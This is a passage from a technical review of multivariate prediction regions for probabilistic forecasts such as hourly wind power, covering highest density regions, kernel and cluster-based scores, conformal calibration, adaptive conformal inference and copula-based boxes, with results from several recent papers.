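A union of ellipses can follow a forecast with several peaks, but the forecaster has to choose the number of ellipses, and an ellipse fits curved dependence badly. For example, wind power rises steeply with wind speed, levels off at full capacity and drops to zero when a storm forces the turbines to shut down. An ellipse around joint scenarios of wind speed and power contains many combinations that cannot happen. Other methods take the region's shape from the forecast distribution or from the scenarios.

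### The smallest region for its probability

A highest density region contains every outcome whose predictive density f is at least some cut-off:

R = { y : f(y) ≥ f_α }

The cut-off f_α is the largest number that gives the region a probability of at least 1−α. *Conformal Prediction for Compositional Data* (Amaral, Cabezas and colleagues, 2025) credits Rob Hyndman with highlighting in 1996 that no region with the same probability has a smaller volume.

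The proof is short. Suppose R has probability exactly 1−α, and let S be any other region with at least that probability. Set aside the part that R and S share. The rest of S then has at least as much probability as the rest of R. Density is at least f_α throughout the rest of R and below f_α throughout the rest of S, so

vol(R∖S) ≤ P(R∖S)/f_α ≤ P(S∖R)/f_α ≤ vol(S∖R)

where R∖S is the part of R outside S. Adding back the shared part shows that S is at least as large as R.

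Letting the scenarios determine the shape can make a region smaller when the forecast has two peaks. Suppose a weather front is equally likely to have reached a wind farm by 1 pm or not, and output is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both cases, with means 6 apart. The shortest single interval with 90% probability has length 8.6. The highest density region with the same probability consists of two intervals, one around each mean, with a total length of 6.6.

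The region is smallest only under the forecast distribution, and if the forecast density is wrong, the region has the wrong shape. Which region is smallest also depends on the scale of measurement. Converting megawatts to kilowatts makes no difference, but taking logarithms does, because a nonlinear change of scale stretches some parts of the space more than others. No scoring rule can be used to consistently grade forecasts of this smallest region, so its optimality does not give us a way to compare forecasters.

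### Finding the cut-off from scenarios

Finding f_α by integrating a density over 24 dimensions is hopeless, but Hyndman's method needs only random draws. If Y is a draw from the forecast distribution, f(Y) is at least f_α with probability 1−α. The cut-off is therefore the α-quantile of the single number f(Y), as *Nonparametric estimation of directional highest density regions* (2020) explains. The steps are:

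1. Compute the density f(x) of each scenario x.
2. Sort the densities.
3. Discard the share α of scenarios with the lowest densities, and take the lowest remaining density as f_α.
4. To check whether an outcome y lies in the region, compute f(y) and compare it with f_α.

With 1,000 scenarios and a nominal level of 90%, the cut-off is the 101st smallest density, and 900 scenarios lie inside the region. When there are many dimensions, the densities are tiny, so it is safer to compute their logarithms.

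This works directly for the copula scenarios described earlier, because both the Gaussian copula and the vine copula have an explicit density. The joint density is the product of the marginal densities and the copula density c:

f(y) = c(u₁, …, u_d) × f₁(y₁) × … × f_d(y_d)

where uₖ is the forecast probability of a value up to yₖ. Wind power needs some care here. A farm may have a positive probability of producing exactly zero, and no ordinary density can represent that.

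The density cut-off should change with the forecast. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which a method applies one cut-off to every case. The most uncertain forecasts spread their probability so thinly that the density never reached the cut-off for a 20% or 40% region, so those regions were empty. A single cut-off gives the smallest average volume when the density is correct, but does so by covering uncertain cases less often.

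### When only draws are available

Diffusion models and weather ensembles produce scenarios without a density that is easy to evaluate. The forecaster can estimate one by placing a small bump, or kernel, on each of the m scenarios and averaging:

f̂(y) = (1/m) Σₛ K_h(y − xₛ)

K_h is usually a normal density with standard deviation h, the bandwidth. A small bandwidth gives a spiky estimate and a large one blurs the distribution. Scott's rule, a common default, sets h to m^(−1/(d+4)) standard deviations. The table shows how quickly this becomes impractical.

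| Quantities (d) | Bandwidth with 500 scenarios | Scenarios needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 8.2 million |
| 24 | 0.80 | 134 billion |

With 24 quantities, each bump is almost as wide as the whole distribution, and the estimated distribution is 28% too wide in every direction. The bumps still barely overlap, because the scenarios are so far apart in 24 dimensions. If the quantities are independent standard normals, a new draw is typically 4.4 from the nearest of 500 scenarios and about 4.9 from the centre of the distribution. With two quantities, the nearest scenario is typically only 0.07 away.

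This makes it dangerous to set the cut-off with the scenarios that built the estimate. Each scenario sits on top of its own bump, which contributes almost all of its estimated density. A new draw has no bump of its own, and in the 24-dimensional example its estimated density is typically less than a hundred-thousandth of any scenario's. A "90%" region would then exclude almost every new draw. *Bandwidth selection for kernel density estimators of multivariate level sets* (2018) describes a second version of Hyndman's method, which avoids using the scenarios twice by drawing fresh points from the estimated density and taking the quantile from those. But the fresh points still cannot correct the estimate's excess width. *Nonparametric estimation of directional highest density regions* likewise notes that the quantile can be computed as accurately as the user likes, and that the difficulty is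 estimating the density from too little data.

The average distance to nearby scenarios can also stand in for density. A short average distance means the point lies in a dense area. *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026) uses the nearest √m scenarios, where m is the total number, so it uses 22 when there are 500. This method needs no bandwidth, but high dimension is still a problem because the nearest scenarios are then not much closer than the others. The simple algorithm also takes time proportional to m², because it compares every pair of scenarios.

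### Balls around the scenarios

In probabilistic conformal prediction, the nonconformity score is the distance from an outcome to its nearest scenario. The region is a union of balls of equal radius, one around each scenario, so it can have several pieces or follow a curve. The method works with any model that produces draws.

The radius has to come from other data, because every scenario is at distance zero from itself. In the example of ten scenarios for a wind farm's output in two successive hours, we can measure the distance from each scenario to the nearest of the other nine. These distances run from 3.6 to 13.0 MW, and the eighth smallest is 9.2 MW. Ten discs with that radius form an 80% region with an area of about 1,490 MW². The disc around the outlying scenario (72, 58) accounts for about 200 MW² of this. The 80% ellipse had an area of 475 MW², but this makes it look better than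 it is, because its threshold came from the same scenarios as its shape.

At low levels the region breaks into pieces. At 20%, the radius is 3.6 MW and the ten discs form six pieces scattered across the whole range of the forecast. A 20% highest density region for a forecast with one peak would be a single small area around the peak. Dheur and colleagues saw the same fragmentation in their examples, where low-level regions looked like balls around individual draws. If the model also supplies a density, one remedy is to keep only the share 1−α of scenarios with the highest density and draw balls around those.

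The original method has another weakness. It uses one radius for every forecast, so the volume of the region can never exceed the number of scenarios times the volume of one ball. On a very uncertain day, that may be too little to contain the outcome with the stated probability. Dheur and colleagues let the radius adapt by drawing a second set of scenarios. Before any correction from past outcomes, their method amounts to this:

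1. Draw L scenarios and use them as the centres of the balls.
2. Draw K more scenarios, and find each one's distance to the nearest centre.
3. Set the radius to the 1−α quantile of these distances.

They used 100 draws in each set, so the radius of a 90% region is the 90th smallest distance. The balls are small on a calm day, when the draws in both sets lie close together, and larger on a stormy day, when the draws spread out. Dheur and colleagues prove that the result is the highest density region of an artificial density, formed by putting a round bump on each centre and taking the highest bump at every point. The method's main limitation is that its region is the smallest for this artificial density, which may be a poor approximation to the forecast distribution, especially in many dimensions.

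### Grouping scenarios into clusters

A compromise between one ellipsoid and a ball for every scenario is to let the scenarios form groups. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, divide each forecast's scenarios into K clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. For each cluster they compute the mean μₖ, the covariance matrix Σₖ and the share wₖ of scenarios in it. The score is

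s(y) = −log maxₖ wₖ N(y; μₖ, Σₖ)

where N is the normal density. The region is a union of at most K ellipsoids, each with its own size and tilt. A cluster with few scenarios has a low weight, which shrinks its ellipsoid or removes it entirely, so a stray scenario has less influence than in a union of equal balls.

Yang and colleagues choose K to minimise volume on data not used to set the threshold. When K equals the number of scenarios, the method reduces to the union of equal balls. If the forecast distribution is a single normal distribution, their region approaches the highest density region as the number of scenarios grows, while the union of equal balls does not.

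Both methods achieved close to 90% coverage in tests at the 90% level, which used 30 scenarios per forecast from a flow-matching model on synthetic data, regression datasets and simulated June rainfall. On most datasets, clustering reduced the number of convex pieces from 30 to three or fewer. The clustered regions also had 14% less volume than the equal balls for rainfall in Miami and Key West, which is strongly correlated, and 6% less for average rainfall in the northern and southern hemispheres, which is only weakly correlated.

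The simpler shape is a more convincing result than the smaller volume, because a method that can choose equal balls whenever they are smaller should rarely lose to them on volume. It did choose 30 clusters for taxi drop-off locations. The tests also had at most four quantities. With 24 hours and 30 scenarios, three clusters would have about ten scenarios each, too few to estimate a 24 × 24 covariance matrix. Yang and colleagues suggest using a diagonal matrix or another simple structure then, which ignores some or all of the correlation within each cluster.

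### A kernel score that keeps track of direction

Density estimates ignore an advantage of ellipsoids, which is that a covariance matrix describes the directions in which errors usually spread. Meyer and Xu (2026), in *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction*, combine the two. They start from past forecast errors e₁, …, e_T and measure the similarity of two errors with a kernel:

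k(e, e′) = exp(−‖e − e′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical errors and falls towards zero with distance, at a rate set by the length ℓ. After centring the kernel, so that similarities are relative to the average error, the score of a new error e is

s(e) = k(e, e) − k(e)ᵀ (K + γI)⁻¹ k(e)

Here k(e) lists the similarities between e and the past errors, K contains the similarities between every pair of past errors, I is the identity matrix and γ is a smoothing constant. The first term is low where past errors are dense. The second lowers the score further in directions where past errors vary a lot. When γ is very large, the second term disappears and the regions become those of a kernel density estimate. If the kernel is instead the dot product eᵀe′, the score gives the same regions as a slightly regularised Mahalanobis distance.

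Their synthetic test had 10,000 cases with two quantities whose errors were non-normal and nonlinearly dependent. They fitted a linear model and a neural network, and repeated the test with 30 random splits of the data. At levels from 90% to 99%, the kernel regions were 9% to 33% smaller than Mahalanobis ellipsoids and 15% to 21% smaller than regions based only on the density term. The advantage over ellipsoids was greatest at high levels; with the neural network, it was 9% at the 90% level and 33% at the 99% level. An ellipsoid has to grow in every direction to cover a few extreme errors in one direction, while the kernel region can extend toward those errors alone.

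On three real datasets with 2 to 10 quantities, the reduction ranged from 9% to 93%. The table gives the average size of the kernel regions relative to ellipsoids for house-sale data, as a volume and as a width per dimension.

| Quantities (d) | Volume, 90% level | Width, 90% level | Volume, 99% level | Width, 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 93% | 70% | 84% |
| 4 | 48% | 83% | 31% | 74% |
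| 6 | 22% | 78% | 14% | 72% |
| 8 | 14% | 78% | 7% | 72% |
| 10 | 21% | 86% | 8% | 78% |

The regions are clearly smaller, but their advantage in width stops growing beyond six quantities. Density alone did worse than the ellipsoid in most tests with six or more quantities, so the directional term matters most when there are many quantities and density is hardest to estimate.

Meyer and Xu stopped at ten quantities because the number of random points needed to estimate the volumes grows exponentially with the dimension, so there is no evidence yet for a 24-hour forecast. Their region has the same shape for every forecast, and only its centre moves. A forecaster could probably let the shape vary by replacing past errors with the deviations of the day's scenarios from their mean.

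### Mapping a ball onto the forecast

Some generative models turn a vector z of independent standard normal values into a scenario y through an invertible function, y = Q(z). Dheur and colleagues draw the region in the latent space, the space of z. Their score is the distance of Q⁻¹(y) from zero, so the region is a ball in latent space, which Q stretches and bends into the shape of the forecast. If the model is correct, the ball's radius is the same as for a normal ellipsoid. Checking whether an outcome lies in the region takes one evaluation of Q⁻¹ and no scenarios.

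The ellipsoid drawn around the Gaussian copula's normal values and converted back to megawatts is a simple version of this.

A ball in the latent space does not usually map to the smallest region for the outcome. For example, if the logarithm of a quantity is standard normal, the central 90% interval for the logarithm maps to an interval from 0.19 to 5.18 for the quantity itself. The 90% highest density region runs from 0.04 to 3.61 and is 28% shorter. A continuous function also maps a ball to a connected region, which cannot split into separate parts around two peaks. In Dheur and colleagues' example with two peaks, the latent-space region joined them through unlikely outcomes. Some users may prefer a connected region because it is easier to interpret. Others can compute a highest density region from the same model's density, which is often available from the inverse function.

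An earlier method, ST-DQR, learns a flexible region in the latent space. It maps a grid of points from that region to the outcome space and draws balls around them. This allows more varied shapes, but the number of grid points grows quickly with dimension.

### Quantiles from optimal transport

A 90% interval for one quantity comes from sorting its possible values. Vectors have no natural order, so statisticians have proposed several substitutes. *Estimation procedures for a semiparametric family of bivariate copulas* (2011) treats the smallest set with a given probability as a multivariate quantile. *Quantile Surfaces* (Bieshaar, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) describes each outcome by its direction and distance from a central forecast, and uses a neural network to predict a quantile of the distance for each direction. The resulting regions can be lopsided, but the method assumes a single-peaked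 distribution and a boundary that every ray from the centre crosses only once.

Optimal transport orders forecast errors without these restrictions. It matches each error to a point in a ball, usually by minimising the total squared distance between matched points. An error's rank is the distance of its matched point from the centre. To decide whether a possible outcome belongs in the region, one version adds its error to n past errors and matches all n + 1 to random points in the ball. The outcome belongs if its point is among the fraction 1−α of points closest to the centre.

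Squared distance treats every direction alike, which may produce an unnecessarily large region. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Volume Optimal Transport for Multivariate Conformal Prediction*, replace it with the cost

(e − u)ᵀ M (e − u)

for an error e and a point u in the ball. They learn the matrix M by fitting a smooth map from the ball to the errors, calculating how much it expands volume and adjusting M to reduce the result. For errors with an elliptical distribution and covariance Σ, the best M is proportional to Σ^(−1/2), and the region is the highest density ellipsoid.

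They first compared methods on three two-dimensional error distributions, including one shaped like a five-pointed star and one like a clover, with 100 repetitions at the 90% level. Their method's regions had the smallest average area and came closest to the highest density region in all three. The advantage over ordinary transport was small when the star or clover was only slightly elongated and grew as the shape became longer and thinner.

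A second version of the method adapts to the inputs by learning a separate matrix and map at each of a limited number of input values. Each new case uses the matrix and map from the nearest value. The table compares this version's width per dimension on five real datasets with the widths of Braun and colleagues' norm balls and two other conformal methods, one of which gives more weight to similar past cases. All had coverage of about 90%.

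| Dataset (quantities) | Standard conformal | Norm ball | Locally weighted | Minimum-volume transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (2) | 1.47 | 1.34 | 1.87 | 1.11 |
| Bias (2) | 2.16 | 2.18 | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| Taxi (2) | 3.46 | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.70 |
| rf1 (8) | 1.72 | 1.29 | 2.09 | 1.31 |
| scm1d (16) | 2.03 | 4.27 | 2.88 | 1.76 |

The transport regions were the smallest on four of the five datasets, and the difference on rf1 was within the margin of error. On scm1d they were 13% narrower per dimension than the standard regions, so they had about a tenth of the volume.

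The comparison with norm balls is less secure. Braun and colleagues reported a width of 1.47 for their method on scm1d, compared with 4.27 here. They trained the predictor together with the shape, whereas Zhang and colleagues reduced the inputs to at most eight components and gave every method the same simple linear predictor. The norm balls' result here also varied greatly between splits of the data. High dimension is a problem for transport too, because Zhang and colleagues fit their maps with a kernel density estimate and Scott's rule.

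### Regions that can only answer yes or no

Flexible regions are hard to display. The R package hdrcde, which implements Hyndman's methods, computes highest density regions only in one and two dimensions. A grid with ten values for each of 24 hours would have 10²⁴ points. Amaral and colleagues make grids more manageable for outcomes that are shares of a whole, such as the time spent in different stages of sleep. They first find a simple region that contains the one they want, then search a grid inside it. In their simulations, the resulting region had a smaller area and less excess coverage than the simple one, but the method is still suited only to outcomes with a few components.

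Even in one dimension, a complicated region may be less useful than a slightly larger simple one. Yang and colleagues give the example of a wind farm operator who could receive either of two prediction regions for the next hour's wind speed: a single interval from 10 to 20 m/s, or four intervals within that range, with gaps as narrow as 0.04 m/s. The operator cannot tell whether the gaps are real or come from chance features of the scenarios.

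These regions are also hard to optimise over. Yang and colleagues note that when the problem is convex and the region is made of convex pieces, computing time grows in proportion to the number of pieces, so 30 balls take about 30 times as long as one. Highest density regions and kernel regions usually don't come divided into convex pieces. Methods that need many draws to score each outcome are also slow to calibrate and test. In Dheur and colleagues' comparison of nine methods, those that needed many draws typically took 100 to 200 times as long as the others.

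In many dimensions, it may only be practical to test whether a given outcome lies inside the region. This test is enough to measure coverage, but it does not give the highest output at noon within the region or the worst case for a plan. A forecaster can approximate both by drawing many scenarios, keeping those that pass the test and taking the most extreme one. This generally understates the region's extreme, because the region also contains outcomes between and beyond the scenarios. A plan that is safe for every retained scenario can still fail elsewhere in the region, so the region's nominal level does not apply to the plan.

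## Correcting the size of the region with past outcomes

Scenarios are draws from the model's distribution, so a region that holds 90% of them has a 90% chance of containing the outcome only if the model is right.

When scenarios understate the spread of the forecast errors, a joint region loses much more coverage than a single interval does. Suppose the errors for the 24 hours of a day are independent and normally distributed, and are 20% larger than the scenarios imply. A marginal 90% interval then contains its hour's value 83% of the time, but a 90% box contains all 24 values only 65% of the time.

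Real models are often further off. Li and colleagues tested 90% regions taken directly from the scenarios of eight forecasting models. Averaged over the datasets, the best model's regions contained 82% of outcomes and the worst model's 37%. Some of this shortfall may come from having only 100 scenarios per forecast, since one dataset has 862 quantities.

Conformal calibration corrects such shortfalls by setting the threshold from past outcomes instead.

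### Split conformal calibration

The usual version is called "split" because it uses one part of the data to fit the model and another to set the threshold:

1. Fix the forecasting model and the score s without using the n past cases reserved for calibration.
2. For each of those cases, make a forecast from the information available at the time, and compute the score of the actual outcome.
3. Compute k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and set the threshold c to the k-th smallest score. If k is larger than n, c is infinite.
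4. For a new forecast, the region is every outcome whose score is at most c.

With 99 past days and a nominal level of 90%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose the score is the largest standardised deviation over 24 hours of wind power. If 90% of the scenarios score below 2.2 but the 90th smallest past score is 2.9, the band has to extend 2.9 standard deviations on either side of the mean instead of 2.2, which makes it 32% wider at every hour.

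If the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, the region contains the new outcome with probability at least 1−α. The proof is a short argument about ranks. Every ordering of the n+1 cases is equally likely, and we fixed the score in advance, so every ordering of their n+1 scores is equally likely too. If there are no ties, the new score therefore has the same chance of taking each rank from 1 to n+1. It is at most c exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n+1 scores, which has probability

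k/(n+1) ≥ 1−α

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1) to the coverage, and ties can only increase it. With 99 past days, the probability is exactly 90%.

The new case counts as one of the n+1, which matters when the record is short. The polyhedra in an earlier section used the 54th smallest of 60 past scores for a 90% region. By the rank argument, that score gives a coverage of only 54/61, or 88.5%, so the conformal rule would choose the 55th. Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026) point out in *Approximate full-conformal multi-task regression with reproducing kernels* that the region includes every possible outcome if α is below 1/(n+1). A useful 90% region therefore needs at least 9 past cases, and a 99% region at least 99.

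The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the forecaster might have had. For one particular set, the region's long-run coverage may be higher or lower. Dheur and colleagues show that it follows a beta distribution, which gives these figures for a 90% region:

| Past cases | Score used as threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th smallest | 90.0% | 9.0 points |
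| 50 | 46th smallest | 90.2% | 4.1 points |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 90.0% | 3.0 points |
| 365 | 330th smallest | 90.2% | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.0% | 0.9 points |

A forecaster with 99 past days could easily have a region whose true coverage is 87%, without having made any mistake.

### What calibration does not correct

Calibration changes a region's size but not its shape, so a poorly shaped region has to be larger than a well-shaped one to reach the same coverage. Suppose two standard normal quantities have a correlation of 0.9, but the scenarios treat them as independent. The scenarios then give a circular region, which calibration enlarges to an area of about 16.5 to reach 90% coverage. The correctly tilted ellipse has the same coverage with an area of 6.3.

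The guarantee also holds only on average over all situations. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* simulates a single quantity whose error depends on two inputs and is largest when both are high. Split conformal 90% intervals contained 89.8% of outcomes overall, but 99.5% when both inputs were low and 70.6% when both were high. Users probably worry most about the cases where both are high. No method can generally guarantee the right coverage in every situation without further assumptions about the data.

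Dheur and colleagues propose replacing the outcome's score with the share of that day's scenarios that score no higher than the outcome. For example, if the 90th smallest share over 99 past days is 0.97, today's region extends to the 97th percentile of today's scenario scores. The threshold on the original score therefore rises on days when the scenarios are more spread out. If the forecast distribution is correct, the share has the same uniform distribution every day, so coverage approaches the nominal level in each situation as the numbers of scenarios and past cases grow.

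This score works poorly when the scenarios are far too narrow. If outcomes score higher than every scenario on more than about 10% of past days, the threshold is 1 and the 90% region includes everything. A score based on distance does not have this problem, because it measures how far beyond the scenarios an outcome lies.

Razafindrakoto and colleagues note that splitting the data also leaves less for fitting the model, which makes the predictions more variable and the regions larger. The original method, full conformal prediction, needs no split. It adds each possible outcome to the data in turn, refits the model, and keeps that outcome in the region if its score is not unusually high compared with the others. This normally requires infinitely many refits, but for one family of regression models, Razafindrakoto and colleagues show how to compute a region that contains the full conformal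 one.

Forecasters who archive their operational forecasts can largely avoid the problem. The model produced those forecasts before the outcomes occurred, so they can serve as calibration cases without reducing the training data. The archived forecasts have to come from the current version of the model, or from one with similar errors.

### Nine methods on the same data

Calibration gives every score the right average coverage, so the choice between scores depends on region size, conditional coverage and computing time. Dheur and colleagues compared nine methods, seven existing and two of their own, on 13 datasets, each with 7,207 to 50,000 cases and 2 to 16 outputs. They ran each method ten times per dataset. The table summarises the results when the forecaster was a normalising flow, an invertible generative model. Results were similar with two other types of model.

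| Region | Conditional coverage | Median size | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (two methods) | Intermediate | Large | Shortest |
| Density above one cut-off for all cases | Poor | Small | Short |
| Highest density region for each case | Among the best | Small | Long |
| Balls of one radius around scenarios | Poor | Usually the largest | Long |
| The same, around high-density scenarios only | Poor | Smaller than with all scenarios | Long |
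| Balls around points mapped from a latent region | Poor | Smaller than with all scenarios | Long |
| Balls with a radius for each case (new) | Among the best | Slightly above highest density | Long |
| Ball in the latent space (new) | Among the best | Slightly above highest density | Short |

All nine methods had the expected average coverage. The three with the best conditional coverage were the ones whose thresholds or shapes adapt fully to each forecast. The median sizes of their regions did not differ statistically significantly.

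The single density cut-off had the smallest mean size, but only because it covers uncertain cases too rarely.

A forecaster who has scenarios but no density or invertible model can use only one of the three best methods, the balls with a separate radius for each case. Dheur and colleagues reached similar conclusions for small colour images, which have 3,072 values each.

None of these tests involved forecasting over time. They used thousands of exchangeable cases, while a wind farm with a year of daily forecasts has 365 cases from changing seasons.

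### When errors change over time

Consecutive forecasts are rarely exchangeable. Errors at neighbouring times resemble each other, and their typical size changes with the season, the weather and each new version of the model. Dependence alone is the smaller problem, because if the process is stable and the dependence fades quickly, we can still estimate the usual size of the errors from a long record. A lasting change in error size affects coverage more. If winter errors are 20% larger than the summer errors used to set the threshold, a 90% box for 24 independent hours contains the outcome on only 65% of winter days.

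Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the region as outcomes arrive. It replaces α with a working level αₜ and updates it after every forecast:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which makes the next region larger. A hit raises αₜ by 0.001, so one miss in ten forecasts produces no net change in αₜ.

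This rule controls the average number of misses without assuming exchangeability. When αₜ falls below zero, the region includes every outcome, so the next forecast cannot miss and αₜ rises again. It can therefore never fall below −γ. If αₜ starts at α, adding up the updates over T forecasts shows that the share of misses exceeds α by at most

(α + γ)/(γT)

Over 365 daily forecasts with γ = 0.01, that is 3.0 percentage points, whatever the data look like.

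The guarantee allows regions that include every possible outcome, and it doesn't ensure correct coverage on any particular kind of day. In the simulation with two inputs, adaptive intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes overall but still only 71.4% when both inputs were high. The adjustment can also be slow. If coverage drops to 65%, αₜ at first falls by an average of 0.0025 per forecast, so with daily forecasts it would take at least 20 days to fall from 0.10 to 0.05. A larger γ speeds up the adjustment but makes the size of the region fluctuate more.

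Later versions run several step sizes at once and combine the results. Others adjust the threshold itself. One of these failed badly when *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* tested it on hourly output from a Texas wind farm. Its intervals were only 4 MWh wide and contained 14% of outcomes, while ordinary adaptive intervals were 68 MWh wide and contained 91%. It probably failed because its steps were too small for data measured in MWh. Anyone using an adaptive method should try it on past data first.

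### Shape from today's scenarios, size from recent outcomes

SPACE, the method of Li and colleagues, combines its scenario-based ellipsoid with an adaptive level and a choice of which past scores to use. To set the ellipsoid's size, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Take the 20 most recent scores as a sample of current conditions.
2. Compare them with the 20 scores before that, then the previous 30, and so on up to 300. If conditions have not changed, the recent scores should be spread evenly through the ranks of the older ones.
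3. Stop extending the window when the ranks are too uneven, and keep the last length that passed.
4. Set the threshold to the 1−αₜ quantile of the scores in the window and the 20 recent ones.
5. When the outcome arrives, update αₜ.

Each comparison uses three measures of error: the ellipsoidal distance, the largest standardised error and the error along the direction in which training errors varied most. The method also tests newly added scores separately, because a few unsuitable scores could otherwise go unnoticed in a long run of suitable ones.

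The published settings make this test very lenient. When all 29 window lengths are available, the test rejects a block only if the distribution of the 20 ranks differs from an even spread by at least 0.90, on a scale with a maximum of 1. That happens only if nearly all the recent scores lie in the highest or lowest tenth of the older ones. Moderate changes will usually leave the window unchanged, so the adaptive level may account for much of the correction.

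Li and colleagues tested SPACE and MultiDimSPCI on 54 combinations of dataset and forecasting model. The average coverage gap was 0.3 percentage points for SPACE and 3.2 for MultiDimSPCI, which uses past errors for the shape and a calibration window of fixed length. SPACE's coverage was within five points of the 90% target in every combination, compared with 76% of combinations for MultiDimSPCI.

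SPACE's coverage was also steady over time. Within runs of 30 consecutive forecasts, it differed from 90% by 3.2 to 5.5 points on average, depending on the dataset. A perfectly calibrated region with independent misses would differ by about 4.3 points by chance, so there was little left to improve. On electricity consumption, coverage was more than ten points from the target in 36% of runs for MultiDimSPCI and 2% for SPACE. On the most stable dataset, MultiDimSPCI did slightly better.

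The sizes of the regions are much less consistent. MultiDimSPCI usually produces smaller regions, but this advantage depends heavily on the data and the model. The table gives four examples, with the difference in volume converted to a width per dimension.

| Data and forecasting model | Quantities | MultiDimSPCI's coverage gap | SPACE's width relative to MultiDimSPCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, CSDI | 8 | 1.8 points | 0.18 |
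| Weather, CSDI | 21 | 0.7 points | 5.7 |
| Electricity, DeepAR | 321 | 13.9 points | 1.2 |
| Electricity, NsDiff | 321 | 7.9 points | 114 |

In the last row, SPACE's coverage was within 0.1 points of 90%, but a region 114 times as wide in each dimension has no practical use. The DeepAR scenarios for the same data gave a region of reasonable size, so the NsDiff scenarios are probably the main cause. Both models also supplied only 100 scenarios for 321 quantities, too few to determine a covariance matrix. For the weather data, too, past errors gave a much better shape than the scenarios did. It is therefore worth computing both shapes on past data before choosing one.

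Li and colleagues also bound the method's coverage error at any given time. The bound adds up the chance of choosing the wrong window, the distance between αₜ and α, a term 1/(n+1), where n is the number of scores in the ideal window, and the error in the scenarios' covariance matrix, with a small allowance for that matrix being unusually inaccurate. It assumes that the history divides into separate periods and that forecasts and outcomes are exchangeable within each one. Hourly weather is not exchangeable, because neighbouring hours are alike even when the climate is stable, so the bound is more useful for identifying sources of error than as a guarantee.

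Gradual change is difficult for the method because the recent scores never look clearly different from the older ones, and frequent change is difficult because few comparable scores exist. The tests also covered only one step ahead, so they measured joint coverage over several variables at a single time and don't show how well SPACE would work for a 24-hour path.

### Boxes from past errors

Copula-based conformal methods use past errors to set both the shape and the size of a box. The simplest version uses the same marginal level for every quantity. At a marginal level of 97%, for example, the box extends above and below the forecast of each quantity by the 97th percentile of its past absolute errors. The method raises the level until the box contains 90% of the past error vectors. This is much like adjusted intervals, with past errors in place of scenarios. It also uses the same cases twice,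 first to compute the percentiles and then to choose the level.

Coverage is therefore exact only in the limit of a very long record, as Rousseau and Messoudi (2026) explain in *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*. Other versions fit a Gaussian or another standard copula to the errors, and also require that copula to be correct.

In the tests by Li and colleagues, the average coverage gap was 16.5 points for the simplest version, 13.0 for a Gaussian copula and 5.7 for CopulaCPTS, a variant for multi-step time series. The first two did worst on road traffic, where their 90% boxes contained only 24% to 53% of outcomes. That dataset has 862 quantities and about 700 calibration cases. For each quantity, a new error exceeds the largest of 700 past errors with probability 1/701, so an average of 1.2 quantities per forecast would fall outside even a box that contains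 every past error. For most of the models, the Gaussian copula's boxes were the same size at the 90% and 95% levels, apparently because the 90% boxes already extended to the largest past errors.

Rousseau and Messoudi give a box with a finite-sample guarantee that needs only one calibration set. With 99 past cases and a nominal level of 90%, the steps are:

1. For each quantity k, sort the 99 absolute errors. Call the 89th smallest Lₖ and the 90th smallest Uₖ.
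2. Score each past case by its largest ratio of error to Lₖ over all quantities.
3. Set c to the 90th smallest score.
4. Extend the box by c × Uₖ on either side of the forecast for quantity k.

Treating all 100 cases alike would require scaling each quantity by the 90th smallest of all 100 errors, including the new one. That value is unknown, but it always lies between Lₖ and Uₖ, so using Lₖ in the scores and Uₖ in the widths makes the box large enough in every case.

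They tested the box with random-forest predictions on 29 datasets with 2 to 16 outputs. At the 90% level, its average coverage ranged from 87.2% to 93.6% across datasets and was within two percentage points of the target for most of them. At that level, its volume also ranked better on average than those of three earlier methods. A region made of several overlapping boxes was usually smaller still, but it can need up to 2ᵈ boxes for d outputs, or about 17 million for 24 hourly values.

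These methods can fail when errors are exactly zero. In one dataset, the model predicted one output perfectly in more than 80% of cases. One version of the overlapping boxes scaled each output by the 80th percentile of its errors. That scale was zero for this output, and the boxes' coverage fell to 79%. As with maximum-deviation bands, a forecaster should treat such outputs separately.

The basic box has the same width for every forecast. A forecaster who has scenarios can divide each error by the scenarios' standard deviation for that quantity before step 1, then multiply the final widths by today's standard deviations. This makes the box wider on uncertain days, and the guarantee still holds because the calculation treats past and new cases in the same way.

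### Theory for multi-step forecasts

Multi-step forecasts often overlap. If a forecaster predicts the next 24 hourly values every hour, consecutive outcomes share 23 of their 24 values, and 1,000 scores cover only about 42 separate days. The latest forecast that can be fully scored was also issued a day earlier. Issuing the forecast once a day avoids the overlap, although outcomes on neighbouring days may still be related.

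*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, from November 2026, works out the loss caused by this overlap. Its method, TRACK-J, divides the squared error at each step by that step's recent average and uses the mean of these ratios as the score. The region is an untilted ellipsoid, so it ignores correlation between steps. To choose the threshold, TRACK-J gives more weight to past cases whose inputs, such as wind speed, resemble today's.

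The theory replaces exchangeability with three main assumptions. The series must be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. Dependence between distant times must fade fast enough, and the distribution of the scores must change smoothly with the inputs. The difference between actual and nominal coverage is then at most a constant times

n^(−ζ/(2ζ+q)) + √((M + L + 2H)/n)

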